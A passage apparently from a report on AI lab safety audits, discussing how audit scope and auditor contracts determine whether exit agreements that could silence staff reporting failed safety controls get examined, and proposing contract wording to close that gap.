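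The scope that each lab agrees with its auditor determines whether anyone will ask about the exit papers. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord doesn't define who may do the work or what independence requires, and warns that readers can mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for a broader endorsement. Desai's firm sells assessments of this kind and would benefit from stricter standards, but the criticism is sound. Two labs could both meet the commitment even if only one of their auditors knew about the exit papers and read them.

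A lab could require its auditor to check for this conflict by adding one sentence to the auditor's contract: "The Auditor will examine whether any agreement or policy could discourage current or former staff from reporting that a safety control has failed." The audit should also cover that contract, because it will probably contain a confidentiality clause from the lab's standard supplier form, which could prevent the auditor from publishing what it finds.
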